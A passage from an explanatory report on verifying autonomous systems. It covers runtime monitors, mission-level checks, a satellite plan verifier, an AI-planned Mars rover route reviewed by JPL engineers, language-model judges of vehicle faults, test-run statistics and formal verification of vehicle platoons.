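A monitor can keep every decision safe and still make the mission fail. Suppose the rotorcraft has to inspect a pipeline that runs 50 metres inside the boundary. Because its learned planner might turn towards the boundary at any moment, the monitor applies the 65-metre limit whichever way the aircraft is heading. Whenever the planner correctly follows the pipeline at 20 metres per second, the monitor stops it, so the aircraft stays inside the boundary but never inspects the pipeline. At 15 metres per second, the limit would shrink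 to about 41 metres and the inspection could go ahead, but the planner will slow down only if its designers have built the monitor's rule into it.

Occasional needless interventions can also stop most missions from finishing. If a mission has 20 stages, and the monitor has a 5 per cent chance of needlessly sending the aircraft home in each, only 36 per cent of missions will finish. Cutting the chance to 1 per cent raises this to 82 per cent. Loosening the switching condition usually reduces needless interventions, but the monitor will then miss more of the dangerous commands.

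Sending decisions to a person causes delay instead. At the 43 per cent rate in the table, a search that produced 20 plans near the expected area would send about nine of them to an operator, who would need roughly 45 minutes to review them at five minutes each. The aircraft carry on with their existing tasks while they wait, so the delay doesn't endanger them, but a lost child on a cold mountain may not survive that long. Testers should therefore measure needless interventions as well as missed dangers, and count how many missions succeed with the monitor switched on.

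### Problems without a solution

Leahy and colleagues point out that detecting a problem doesn't determine how the system should respond. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but engineers have to choose whether the car should then brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, and they have to verify that fallback. The right fallback depends on the situation, since stopping is usually safe in a car park but may be fatal on a railway crossing.

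Leahy and colleagues also call for ways to distinguish a system that has left its intended operating conditions from one whose model of those conditions is wrong. The search aircraft have this problem when they find a clue far from the last sighting. The clue may be unrelated to the person, or the person may have walked faster than the probability model allows. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues suggest adding a monitor to assess the envelope's evidence and call for human oversight when that evidence is weak. Someone would have to verify that monitor too, and Leahy and colleagues foresee the same regress for systems that update their own verification.

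KnowNo, the cognition envelope and graded fielding all rely on a person who can answer in time. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* that delays and blackouts in space can make a reply from the ground arrive too late, so designers must specify what a robot may do by itself when that happens. They also find that researchers have not sufficiently tested whether the benefits of pretrained models on Earth carry over to the dynamics and limited computing of space. Similarly, a KnowNo threshold calibrated in a laboratory would have no guarantee in orbit, where conditions differ.

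In 2024 Leahy and colleagues called the verification of opaque AI decisions unsolved, partly because such components are likely to keep changing. Wang and colleagues want developers to test every update to a model's weights separately before release, since an update can alter any of the model's behaviour. Developers can rerun a calibration set of 99 situations in an afternoon. If the evidence is 300 shadow decisions from real missions, they can replay the recorded inputs, but they have to fly again wherever the updated system would have moved its sensors differently.

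## Checking that the mission can still be accomplished after the decision

Once a machine has chosen an action, engineers can treat that action as a specified task. Landing a helicopter at a particular site, with a particular load and wind, has known inputs, known limits and a criterion for passing, even though nobody can list every situation in which the helicopter might decide to land. For example, it must touch down within a marked circle and keep 10 per cent of its power in reserve. Engineers can write these conditions as requirements and check them by calculation, simulation, hardware tests and trials with the people who will use the aircraft.

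The mission check covers more than the chosen action, because a machine can carry out a decision perfectly and still use up something it needs later. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has to inspect three stretches of pipeline and meets a storm after the first. It correctly decides to fly around the storm. The detour adds 8 km, leaving 73 km to fly, including the trip home. The aircraft uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) per kilometre and must land with 180 Wh in reserve.

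| What to check | What the rest of the mission needs | What the aircraft has | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 730 Wh, plus 180 Wh in reserve | 900 Wh | No |
| Time | 61 minutes at 72 km/h | 75 minutes of daylight | Yes |
| Actuator limits | Holding course in a 12 m/s crosswind | Motors that can cope with 15 m/s | Yes |
| Communications | 4 minutes behind a ridge with no radio link | Permission to fly for 5 minutes without one | Yes |
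| Remaining equipment | One thermal camera | One, since the other has failed | Yes |
| Later steps | Inspecting both remaining stretches | Energy for only one | No |

A test of the detour alone would pass, but the mission fails by 10 Wh. Without the detour, the aircraft would have needed only 830 Wh. Skipping the third stretch would save 15 km and get the aircraft home with its reserve intact, so the mission can still succeed if the operators accept two stretches out of three. If they don't, the aircraft needs a bigger battery. Changing the decision logic to fly through the storm would save energy but put the aircraft at risk.

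### What the Pentagon asks testers to measure

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) organizes much of this work by the stages of the OODA loop. For the "act" stage, it asks testers to evaluate:

- the environmental limits within which the system can carry out its actions
- how often subsystems fail
- how much resilience and redundancy the system needs
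- whether its control system is stable
- how well it works with other systems and with people.

The guidebook puts the management of time, energy, power, processor cycles and memory under "decide". For the pipeline aircraft's battery, the decision check therefore covers whether the software correctly budgeted the energy it estimated was available, while the mission check covers whether the battery delivers that much, for example on a cold morning.

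The guidebook also recommends task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks and add more as it matures. Testers break each task into subtasks and measure things like accuracy, efficiency, time to completion and safety. This suits the mission check because each decision becomes a task. Reaching the right end state may not be enough, so the pass criteria also have to cover how the system got there. For example, a helicopter that lands on the correct spot after cutting across another aircraft's path has not done the task acceptably.

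To keep costs down, the Department of Defense advises testers to run large batches of simulations first, then use the results to choose a few conditions for more accurate but more expensive trials. If the trials and simulations disagree, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation, which testers should fix before repeating the batch. They should compare the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose a simulated aircraft always stops in 48 to 52 metres, while the real one takes 35 to 65. Both may average 50 metres, but only the real one will sometimes overshoot a boundary 60 metres away.

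The guidebook warns that testers will overestimate a system if they give its components ideal inputs, without the noise and delays of real hardware. One remedy is to run the software on the vehicle's own computer, connected to a real-time simulation, and check whether its decisions arrive in time. This test is meant to catch delays like the one that sent TALOS towards the trees.

Ground tests of spacecraft can be misleading even when they use real hardware. Wang and colleagues describe experiments on parabolic flights, which briefly reproduce reduced gravity. Wheels had less grip and sank deeper into soil than in ground tests with the same load on the wheel, because gravity also affects how the soil behaves. Testers therefore cannot reproduce a rover's behaviour on Mars just by supporting part of its weight. A robot arm in orbit pushes its own spacecraft around as it moves, so the same command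 moves its gripper differently than when the arm is bolted to a laboratory floor.

### A satellite that checks its own plans

Most observation satellites follow scripts that people have tested on the ground. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio et al., 2020) proposes a way for a satellite to rewrite its script safely. Controllers typically upload commands only four to eight times a day, so a satellite can't respond quickly to an urgent request or to clouds over its target. If a bad command triggers the fail-safe, the satellite abandons its plan, turns its solar panels to the sun and waits for experts, and recovery can take days.

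In the proposed design, controllers send short requests, such as one to download an image. Software on the satellite expands each request into as many as 11 elementary commands and fits them into the existing plan. Doing this well is a difficult optimization problem because delaying one photograph can change how far the satellite has to turn for the next. Mussot and colleagues expect proving such a planner safe to be very complex, so they treat its output as untrusted. A small separate program, the telecommand verifier, accepts or rejects each finished plan before the satellite runs it.

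The verifier contains a model of each piece of equipment. For example, the modulator, which prepares signals for transmission, can be off, switching on, on or switching off, and each switch takes a fixed time. The verifier steps through the plan one controller cycle at a time and rejects the whole plan if it finds a violation of any of these properties:

- Equipment receives a command only in a state that allows it. Switching on a modulator that is already on is an error.
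- The conditions for starting an action hold. The amplifier must be on when the modulator receives its command, and the satellite must not start taking pictures while it points at the sun.
- The conditions for continuing an action hold. The modulator must stay on for the whole download.

Suppose the amplifier takes three cycles to switch on and the modulator takes two. The verifier accepts a plan that switches on the amplifier at cycle 0 and the modulator at cycle 3, starts a ten-cycle download at cycle 5, and switches off the modulator at cycle 16. It rejects the plan if the modulator is switched on at cycle 2, because the amplifier isn't on yet. It also rejects a plan that switches off the modulator at cycle 12, during the download.

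This check needs far less computation than model checking a rational agent, because in this model of the satellite each plan has at most one path. The planner may be able to produce billions of plans, but the verifier has to follow only the one the planner chose.

Mussot and colleagues wrote the model in a notation designed for satellite experts to read. The model condensed three pages of requirements into two, and people could check it against the requirements in a day. A program then translates the model into Lustre, a language for control software, and a certified compiler turns that into code for the satellite. The translation into Lustre is the weak point because an expert still has to review it. To gain confidence in the translation, Mussot and colleagues were exploring two kinds of test: confirming that the verifier rejects every minimal faulty plan, and running plans it accepts in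 a reference simulator.

The case study is based on the specification of AGATA, a laboratory platform for satellite autonomy, so it provides no evidence from orbit. Satellites that write their own commands do exist. eoPortal, a website about satellite missions, describes SONATE, whose planning system can generate a new command list without an operator to turn the satellite towards an event such as a meteor. A telecommand verifier could check such a list before the satellite acted on it.

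The verifier covers only part of the mission check. An empty plan violates none of the properties, so engineers would need to add one such as "the plan includes every urgent image". Commands in the model specify only a time and a duration, so the verifier cannot check whether the camera will point at the right city. The fixed switching times must also be accurate. If an ageing amplifier needs four cycles instead of three, the verifier will accept plans that fail, and only ordinary hardware tests or telemetry can reveal the change.

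### A rover's route checked on Earth

Engineers on the ground can use bigger computers than a satellite carries, and they can look at the plan themselves. JPL did both for two Perseverance drives in December 2025. Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, had chosen the waypoints. It used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and then generated a continuous path between them.

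According to *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Anthropic's account of its own product, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's own markup language. The simulation then checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the way. JPL says it ran its check on the virtual rover to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software.

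JPL's engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one point it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Images from the rover's ground-level cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. Sand can end a mission; an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

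The simulation mainly tested whether the rover could drive the chosen route, which is part of the mission check. The review was closer to a decision check, because the engineers considered whether the route was a good choice. Claude's path through the corridor may have been reasonable given the orbital images, but the engineers had better evidence. More simulation might not have helped, since virtual terrain built from the same orbital images would have the same unclear ripples.

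The Perseverance rover also made some decisions itself after the two checks. Its navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints, so the engineers could not know its exact path before it drove. Machines that revise their decisions while acting are harder to check in two separate steps.

According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve their route-planning time. If simulation and review take as long as before, they will become a larger share of the work.

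### Language models as judges of a faulty vehicle

Equipment can fail after a correct decision, and testers then have to judge whether the machine's behaviour still meets its requirements. In *AIVV*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use language models to make this judgement, and they test the approach on a simulation of the REMUS 100, an uncrewed underwater vehicle.

A neural network predicts the vehicle's heading, and an alarm goes off if the measured heading differs from the prediction by more than a set bound. The bound comes from conformal prediction, the technique behind KnowNo. But a sharp turn or a burst of noise can trigger the alarm just as a broken sensor can. Each alarm therefore goes to three language models with different instructions:

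- The "requirements engineer" assumes there may be a fault and judges whether the vehicle's behaviour still meets its operating requirements.
- The "failure manager" judges whether the deviation is within the limits allowed during a failure, and whether it is growing or shrinking.
- The "system engineer" considers how the vehicle moves and where the alarm is unreliable.

If at least two of the three models vote "fail", the system treats the alarm as a real fault. Otherwise, two more models adjust a copy of the alarm system. The copy replaces the original if it no longer flags the reading. If it still flags the reading, the three models vote again.

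Kwon and colleagues ran 75 trials of each of three manoeuvres. The table gives the share of trials in which the system correctly validated the failure scenario:

| Manoeuvre | Alarm alone | With the three judges | With judges and adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 45% | 99% | 100% |
| Back-and-forth mapping | 0% | 80% | 89% |
| Complex mission | 0% | 73% | 93% |

The judges filter out many false alarms, but the results depend on which model has which role. Kwon and colleagues' best assignment of the five models scored 100 per cent. Of the four other assignments they tried, one scored 93 per cent and three scored between 44 and 56 per cent. The researchers also tested only two kinds of fault, an electrical sensor failure in the first two manoeuvres and a mechanical failure in the third, and always introduced them at the same time step.

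If the judges mistake a real fault for a sharp turn, adjusting the alarm may make it less likely to detect that fault next time.

The main limitation of the mission check is that the system considers only the vehicle's heading. A vehicle can hold its course and still have too little battery to finish its survey. The "system engineer" also proposes new controller settings after a fault, but Kwon and colleagues leave testing them in the running control loop to future work. The experiment therefore shows how well language models recognize a failure, but not whether the vehicle could complete its mission afterwards.

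### How many runs the mission check needs

Whether the possible decisions are few enough to check one by one, as premise 3 requires, depends on how many runs each decision needs. As with shadow decisions, engineers who want 95 per cent confidence in a success rate of at least 99 per cent need enough failure-free runs, n, to satisfy

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 runs without a failure. Suppose an aircraft can make five different decisions, and a typical mission consists of four in a row. There are then 5^4, or 625, possible sequences. The last column assumes that testing continues day and night and that each run takes half an hour, even if it covers a whole sequence.

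| What engineers test | Cases | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 299 | 6 days |
| Each of five decisions | 5 | 1,495 | 31 days |
| Every sequence of four decisions | 625 | 186,875 | 10.7 years |

The requirement is also hard to meet, even for a reliable aircraft. An aircraft that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and a 22 per cent chance of doing so for all five decisions. If the engineers allow one failure per decision, they need 473 runs for each decision instead of 299.

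By the same arithmetic, Perseverance's two successful drives alone would be consistent with a success rate as low as 22 per cent, so JPL's confidence in the routes had to come mostly from the simulation and the engineers' review.

A long climb drains the battery and heats the motors, and a hard landing may bend a leg, so the aircraft may fail at its fourth action even though it can perform that action well when fresh. If decisions didn't change the aircraft's condition, 1,495 runs would be enough. These changes are a serious objection to premise 3, because an autonomous system is useful largely for its ability to combine actions in ways nobody planned.

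Another objection is that a single decision, such as "land", covers many different tasks, because sites, loads and winds vary. The same is true in the satellite model, where larger files take longer to delete, so one delete command covers a potentially unlimited number of cases. This objection is easier to answer, because engineers can test physical performance at the extremes of load and temperature, as they do for ordinary machines. The mission check therefore stays manageable even if the decision check does not.

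### Ways to reduce the number of runs

Engineers can use fewer test runs when different decisions share components. If all five decisions are combinations of climbing, cruising and descending, engineers can test those three manoeuvres with 897 runs. They can also cover sequences of decisions by testing each decision from every relevant starting condition. If earlier actions matter only because they leave the battery charge high or low and the motors hot or cool, there are four starting conditions, so engineers need 5 × 4 × 299, or 5,980, runs instead of 186,875.

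The saving depends on having the right list of conditions. If a bent landing leg also matters but isn't on the list, all 5,980 runs may miss the problem. The Department of Defense warns that subsystems can perform well separately and still fail when combined, so the test programme still has to include some full missions.

Simulation makes the larger number practical. If each simulated sequence took ten seconds, 100 computers could finish all 186,875 in a little over five hours. But this would only establish a 99 per cent success rate in the simulator. If the simulator gives a rover's wheels too much grip, every run will contain the same error. Engineers still have to run enough real trials to show that the simulator is accurate, including for sequences that wear out the hardware.

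A third possibility is to restrict what the machine may do. If the designers allow only two choices after each decision, the number of four-decision sequences falls from 625 to 5 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 40, and testing them all takes 11,960 runs. But the machine becomes less capable, because one of the 585 forbidden sequences might be the only way to finish a mission after an unusual fault. Engineers also have to verify that the software enforces the restriction.

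The satellite and rover cases avoid the problem differently, by checking each plan after the machine has chosen it and before it acts, so the number of possible plans hardly matters. Premise 3 can then be weakened to require only that engineers or software can check any single plan in the time available. But the check relies on a model of the equipment, so engineers still need hardware tests to show that the model is right. The machine also needs a safe fallback if its plan fails the check, such as continuing with the old plan.

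Checking a plan before acting also takes time. JPL could run a simulation before sending drive commands to a Mars rover, but a car with a pedestrian in front of it has to brake immediately. So engineers have to test the brakes beforehand, at different speeds, with different loads, and on wet and dry roads. This is feasible because an emergency stop is a single action that they can test thousands of times on a track.

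## Combining the two results into one claim

The two checks give engineers one set of results about the machine's decisions and another about its ability to carry them out. A buyer wants a single figure for how often the machine will accomplish its mission. Premise 5 is that the two results can be combined into such a figure. This is true for a single decision, but only if the two checks cover the same situations and each part meets the assumptions made in checking the other.

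### The probability of mission success

Suppose that on each flight a delivery drone meets one situation, s, and makes one decision, d. The chance that a flight has situation s, has decision d and also succeeds is the chance of the situation, times the chance of the decision in that situation, times the chance of success given both. Every flight has exactly one situation and one decision, so adding up all the combinations counts each successful flight once:

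P(success) = Σₛ Σ_d P(s) × P(d | s) × P(success | s, d)

The vertical bar means "given". The first probability comes from operating records or forecasts, the second from the decision check, and the third from the mission check.

For example, suppose the drone meets normal wind on 90 per cent of flights and a strong headwind on the other 10 per cent. It decides correctly 98 per cent of the time in normal wind and 90 per cent of the time in a headwind.

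| Wind | Decision | Share of all flights | Success rate | Successes as a share of all flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct | 88.2% | 99% | 87.32% |
| Normal | Wrong | 1.8% | 60% | 1.08% |
| Headwind | Correct | 9.0% | 95% | 8.55% |
| Headwind | Wrong | 1.0% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | | 100% | | 97.15% |

The drone succeeds on 97.15 per cent of flights, including 1.28 percentage points from flights that succeed despite wrong decisions. Engineers who test only how well the drone carries out correct decisions don't know the 60 and 20 per cent figures, so they can claim only a 95.87 per cent success rate. That lower figure is also more stable. The 60 per cent is an average over different mistakes, so a software update could change it by changing which mistakes the drone makes, even if the drone made no more of them.

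### Testing execution only in normal wind

Now suppose the engineers test execution only in normal wind and use the 99 and 60 per cent figures for every flight. They would predict a success rate of 97.91 per cent, which is less than one percentage point too high. But the drone would fail on 2.85 per cent of flights instead of the predicted 2.09 per cent, about 36 per cent more often than the buyer expects.

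The error grows if the buyer uses the drone on a coast where half the flights meet a headwind. The engineers would predict a success rate of 96.7 per cent, but the true rate would be 92.9 per cent, so the drone would fail more than twice as often as predicted.

Leaving a situation off the list causes a similar error, but the error can be no larger than the share of flights on which that situation occurs. If ice forms on the rotors on 1 per cent of flights and nobody has tested this, the success rate is between 96.2 per cent, if all those flights fail, and 97.2 per cent, if they all succeed. This limit is useful only if someone can estimate how often untested situations occur.

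### Reading success as evidence of good decisions

The drone in the example decides correctly on 97.2 per cent of flights and succeeds on almost exactly the same percentage. The two rates match by coincidence and describe different sets of flights. About 46 per cent of the wrong decisions end in success, and about 47 per cent of the failures follow correct decisions. A tester who counted every success as a correct decision and every failure as a wrong one would get the total number of correct decisions nearly right but misjudge 2.6 per cent of flights. In almost half of their investigations, the engineers would then be looking for faults in correct decisions.

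A much worse decision-maker could have the same success rate. Suppose another drone decides correctly on only 80 per cent of flights, but succeeds 99 per cent of the time after a correct decision and 90 per cent of the time after a wrong one. It also succeeds on 97.2 per cent of flights, because its wrong decisions rarely cause a mission to fail where it flies. If it moved to a city where only 20 per cent of its wrong decisions ended in success, its success rate would drop to 83.2 per cent.

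### Hidden links between the checks

One objection to combining the results is that the conditions that make it hard to decide may also make it hard to fly. For instance, if the engineers group gusty and steady headwinds together, the drone may make most of its wrong decisions in the gusts, where it also flies worst. Multiplying the averages for "headwind" would then give the wrong answer.

Engineers can avoid this problem by claiming a minimum success rate instead of an exact one. A flight can fail only if the drone decides wrongly or if it would fail even after deciding correctly. The drone decides wrongly on 2.8 per cent of flights. It would fail after a correct decision on 1 per cent of flights in normal wind and 5 per cent in a headwind, which averages 1.4 per cent. The total failure rate therefore cannot exceed 4.2 per cent, however much these two groups of flights overlap, so the drone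 succeeds on at least 95.8 per cent of flights. This minimum still holds only if both checks use the same mix of situations and if premise 4 is true, that the drone carries out a decision equally well however it reached it.

Another objection is that checking the two parts separately can take more test runs. The calculation above treats the success rates as exact, but tests only give estimates. If the drone passes each check with the 299 failure-free runs calculated earlier, engineers can have 95 per cent confidence in a success rate of at least 99 per cent for that check. The minimum for the whole mission is then 98 per cent, but their confidence in that figure may be only 90 per cent, because each check has a 5 per cent chance of misleading them. To claim 99 per cent for the mission with 95 per cent confidence, they could require each check to show 99.5 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence.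 That takes 736 failure-free runs per check, or 1,472 in total, whereas testing whole missions would take 299.

Flying whole missions may therefore be better for a buyer who wants one figure for one version of the drone in one place. The separate checks are more useful when something changes. For example, engineers can work out the 92.9 per cent rate for the windy coast without flying there.

The engineers should still fly some whole missions. *2.1 System-level verification*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring robots, makes testing the whole system against its safety requirements a separate objective. Whole missions also test the combined figure. At a success rate of 97.15 per cent, the drone should fail about nine times in 300 flights. If it failed 20 times, the engineers would probably have missed a situation or a link between the two checks.

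### Assume-guarantee reasoning

For requirements about what must never happen, engineers may want a proof instead of a percentage. They can combine proofs by assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove that each part of a system behaves properly under certain assumptions about the other parts, then prove that the other parts meet those assumptions.

For the drone, the argument could have three steps:

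1. The decision logic never orders a delivery in a headwind above 12 metres per second.
2. If nobody orders a delivery in a headwind above 12 metres per second, the drone completes every delivery and returns with charge in its battery.
3. Therefore, the decision logic and the drone together complete every delivery that the logic orders.

Neither proof requires the details of the other part. The engineers who prove the second statement need to know what limit the logic's decisions stay within, but not how the logic produces them.

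Both results must define that limit in the same way. Suppose the decision logic uses the average wind over a minute, while the engineers tested the drone in a steady wind. An average of 12 metres per second may include gusts of 16, which the drone has never faced. Both proofs would be valid, but the conclusion would not follow, because the guarantee in step 1 is weaker than the assumption in step 2.

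Circular assumptions are another danger. Suppose the planner never orders a steep climb as long as the motors are cool, and the motors stay cool as long as nobody orders a steep climb. Both statements would still be true if the motors were hot and the planner ordered a steep climb, because neither statement's condition would be met. Engineers can break the circle by showing that the motors are cool and no steep climb is under way at take-off, and that if both conditions have held up to any moment, both will hold at the next.

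A proof of this kind covers every situation that meets its assumptions, so engineers don't need to know how often each situation occurs. It guarantees nothing when the assumptions don't hold. If the assumptions hold on 99.5 per cent of flights, the engineers can claim a success rate of at least 99.5 per cent, but they have to run tests to find out how often the assumptions hold.

### Verifying a vehicle platoon

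A platoon is a line of vehicles on a motorway in which a professional driver drives the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified software that lets vehicles join and leave. In each vehicle, a rational agent makes the decisions and ordinary control software handles speed and steering. A vehicle joins the middle of a platoon as follows:

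1. The agent asks the leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle.
2. The leader tells that vehicle to widen the gap ahead of it from about 5 metres to about 17. When the gap is ready, the leader sends its agreement.
3. The agent starts the lane change, which a human driver carries out.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control and closes up. Within 20 metres of the vehicle in front, it switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
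5. The leader has the gap behind the new vehicle closed and confirms that it has joined.

No single tool could check all of this. AJPF, the model checker that runs an agent's real code, cannot handle time limits and took around 12 hours to verify a single agent. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, took less than three seconds per property for a leader and three followers, but it checks a simplified model instead of the code.

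Kamali and colleagues therefore used each tool on a version of the system that simplifies the part the other tool checks. For AJPF, they removed the clocks from the vehicle and its communications, so that "a reply within three seconds" became "a reply at some time". The simplified vehicle can do everything the original can and more, so any agent property that holds with the simplified vehicle also holds with the original. For Uppaal, they replaced each agent with a model that includes its messages and commands but not its beliefs.

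In their theorem, A is an agent, V its vehicle, C the communications between two vehicles, and ∥ means "running together with". A prime (′) marks a simplified version, φₐ is the set of agent properties and φₜ the set of timing properties. If

- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ satisfies φₐ,
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ satisfies φₐ, and
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ satisfies φₜ,

then the full system, V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂, satisfies both sets. These are some of the properties they verified:

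| Tool | Verified property |
|---|---|
| AJPF | An agent that never believes the leader has agreed never starts a lane change. |
| AJPF | An agent that never believes it has changed lane never switches on automatic speed control. |
| AJPF | An agent that never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front never switches on automatic steering. |
| AJPF | An agent that asks to join, eventually receives agreement and is not yet in the right lane eventually starts a lane change. |
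| Uppaal | When a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind its place has already widened the gap. |
| Uppaal | A vehicle that completes joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, and one that completes leaving takes 30 to 50. |

The agent waits to change lanes until it believes the leader has agreed (the first AJPF property), and the leader agrees only once the gap is open (the first Uppaal property). Together, these properties mean that the agent starts a lane change only when there is room, provided it never believes in an agreement the leader did not send. This conclusion needs both results, because AJPF did not check the other vehicles' spacing and Uppaal did not check the agent's beliefs.

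The theorem requires that no property mix time and belief. "The vehicle finishes within five seconds" is acceptable, and so is "the agent believes the manoeuvre has started", but "within five seconds, the agent believes the manoeuvre has started" is not. This excludes some useful requirements, such as a limit on how long an agent may take to notice that it has lost contact with the leader.

Kamali and colleagues also left out the procedures for keeping the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay and for dissolving it when the delay is permanent. With those procedures included, the agent had so many states that AJPF could not verify any property. The proof therefore doesn't cover decisions that a real platoon would have to make when communication is delayed.

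### Assumptions that cross the boundary

Each half of the platoon proof depends on facts that someone has to establish elsewhere:

| Assumption | Where it matters | How engineers can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs about messages, lanes and distances are true. | Turning a result about beliefs into one about the road | Tests of sensors and communications |
| Vehicles always adjust their gaps in time, although a lane change may take too long. | The timing results | Tests of the vehicles and their controllers |
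| The agent's reasoning takes no significant time. | Separating the agent results from the timing results | Timing tests on the vehicle's computer |
| The simplified agent sends the same messages and commands as the real code. | Applying the Uppaal results to the real agent | Checks of the real code against the simplified agent's behaviour |
| Changing lane is safe. | Any claim about the safety of joining or leaving | A separate proof or test of the manoeuvre |

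Kamali and colleagues partly established the fourth assumption. They built the simplified agents by hand, described their behaviour in temporal logic, and used AJPF to check that description against the real code. They left the control software to standard control engineering methods, so the proof covers the decision check and part of the timing, but most of the mission check remains to be done.

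The timing results show how sensitive a combined proof is to the numbers passed between its two parts. The paper gives 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change and 5 to 15 seconds each for adjusting a gap and closing up. Joining involves one lane change, one closing up and two gap adjustments, which add up to 30 to 70 seconds, but the paper reports 50 to 90. Leaving should take 20 to 40 seconds, but the paper reports 30 to 50. Both reported ranges would fit if adjusting a gap took 15 to 25 seconds, so either the paper misstates that figure or the model contains delays that the paper does not list. An engineer who tested real vehicles against the wrong figure could pass a vehicle that the proof does not cover, or reject one that it does.

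Two years later, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) replaced the assumption that changing lane is safe with a controller that tracks two kinds of space on the road. A vehicle's reservation is the space it occupies plus its braking distance. Its claim, which works like a turn signal, is the space it would move into. The controller turns a claim into a reservation only if the claim overlaps no other vehicle's reservation or claim. If the space is still not free after a set waiting time, the controller abandons the lane change and the agent's attempt to join or leave the platoon fails.

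The agent's code stayed the same, so the researchers did not need to rerun AJPF. They used Uppaal to show that the new controller never brought the system to a standstill, that vehicles could still join and leave, and that the time limits still held. They also adapted an existing computer-checked proof to show that no two reservations ever overlap. Because the agent's decisions had been verified separately, adding a component required new proofs only about that component and its connections.

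The new proof assumes that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that all vehicles, including those outside the platoon, follow the same rules when changing lane near it. A driver who cuts in without warning breaks the second assumption. The researchers replaced one broad assumption about their own vehicle with two about everyone's behaviour. The new assumptions are more precise, but the platoon's designers cannot enforce them.

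The 2018 paper also distinguishes its method from assume-guarantee reasoning in the strict sense, which checks each component in isolation and replaces the others with the guarantees they must keep. The platoon researchers keep every component in the model and simplify some of them, so they don't have to write a guarantee for each one, but they have more states to check. Both methods require someone to compare the simplified part with the real one.

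Real hardware can reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm designed to grasp debris in orbit. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, including where the gripper should touch the target and how much force it should apply. They combined proofs about the software with monitors that checked the requirements while the arm was running. Some requirements appeared to hold in simulation but ran into the limits of the hardware on a physical test rig. If the engineers had relied on the proofs and simulation alone, they would have combined two favourable results into a false claim.

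### The draft IEEE guide

According to IEEE SA's project page, *IEEE Draft Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, the P2817 guide that IEEE is preparing will help developers define their own process for verifying both single components and whole systems, based on their needs and resources. It also covers how to write specifications, combine verification with fault management and run-time assurance, and provide evidence for certification. Redfield, who proposed the three questions about the robot and the cup, chairs the working group.

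According to an earlier description on AI Standards Hub, the practices in the *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems* would apply to everything from the simplest components to the parts that learn or make decisions, including their training data. Its drafters also planned example processes for developers with different sets of verification techniques, and criteria for choosing among them.

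Under P2817, each developer designs the process for combining component and system evidence. The guide's published scope includes no formula or logical rule for doing this. This flexibility suits the field because one team may have readable agent code and another a neural network. It also suits the field because full verification is hard to achieve, according to *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems* (Arab, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026). But two developers could follow the guide and produce evidence of very different strength, so a buyer would need to ask which situations each check covered and who had confirmed the assumptions connecting the checks.

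The guide was still a draft in September 2026. In June, *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) described it as "approaching completion" after six years, and Arab and colleagues expected publication within the year. IEEE SA (2026) does not list it among the approvals for 4 June, 20 July or 17 September. In October 2025, the committee that reviews IEEE's standards projects recommended extending the guide's project to 31 December 2026 (IEEE SA, 2025).

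## Tracing a failure to perception, reasoning, choice or execution

A buyer can make plans knowing only that a drone succeeds on 97.15 per cent of its flights, but engineers who want to improve it need to know whether its decisions or its execution caused the failures. Checking the two separately is of little use if nobody can tell which check to repeat after a failure.

### Why results alone cannot locate a fault

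Suppose a simulated car drives towards a dummy crossing the road and hits it in 40 of 1,000 runs. The software may have mistaken the dummy for a shadow, predicted that it would be out of the way in time, or detected the danger but ordered too little braking. Or it may have ordered enough braking, but the brakes were worn. All four faults produce the same collision. Another 10,000 tests would measure the failure rate more precisely but wouldn't help testers identify the cause. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that mission results and black-box tests alone cannot establish whether a system's decision-making is dependable, so testers have to see inside the system.

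If the software consists of separate modules, the testers can rerun the 40 collisions and correct one stage after another:

| What the testers correct | Collisions left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| The world model, using the simulator's record of the truth | 14 |
| The world model and the predictions | 6 |
| The world model, the predictions and the choice of action | 2 |

Correcting the world model prevents 26 collisions, so perception is the first stage to investigate. The last two collisions must come from the brakes or another part of execution. Porter and colleagues suggest a related procedure for modular systems, in which testers step backward through the stages and vary parts of the recorded data until they find where the error began.

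The counts depend partly on the order in which the testers make the corrections. If the car missed the dummy and also had worn brakes, correcting its world model first does not prevent the collision, so the testers count that run against the brakes. If they had repaired the brakes first, they would have counted the same run against perception. To find such runs, they have to try the corrections in more than one order.

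### Five faults in a decision

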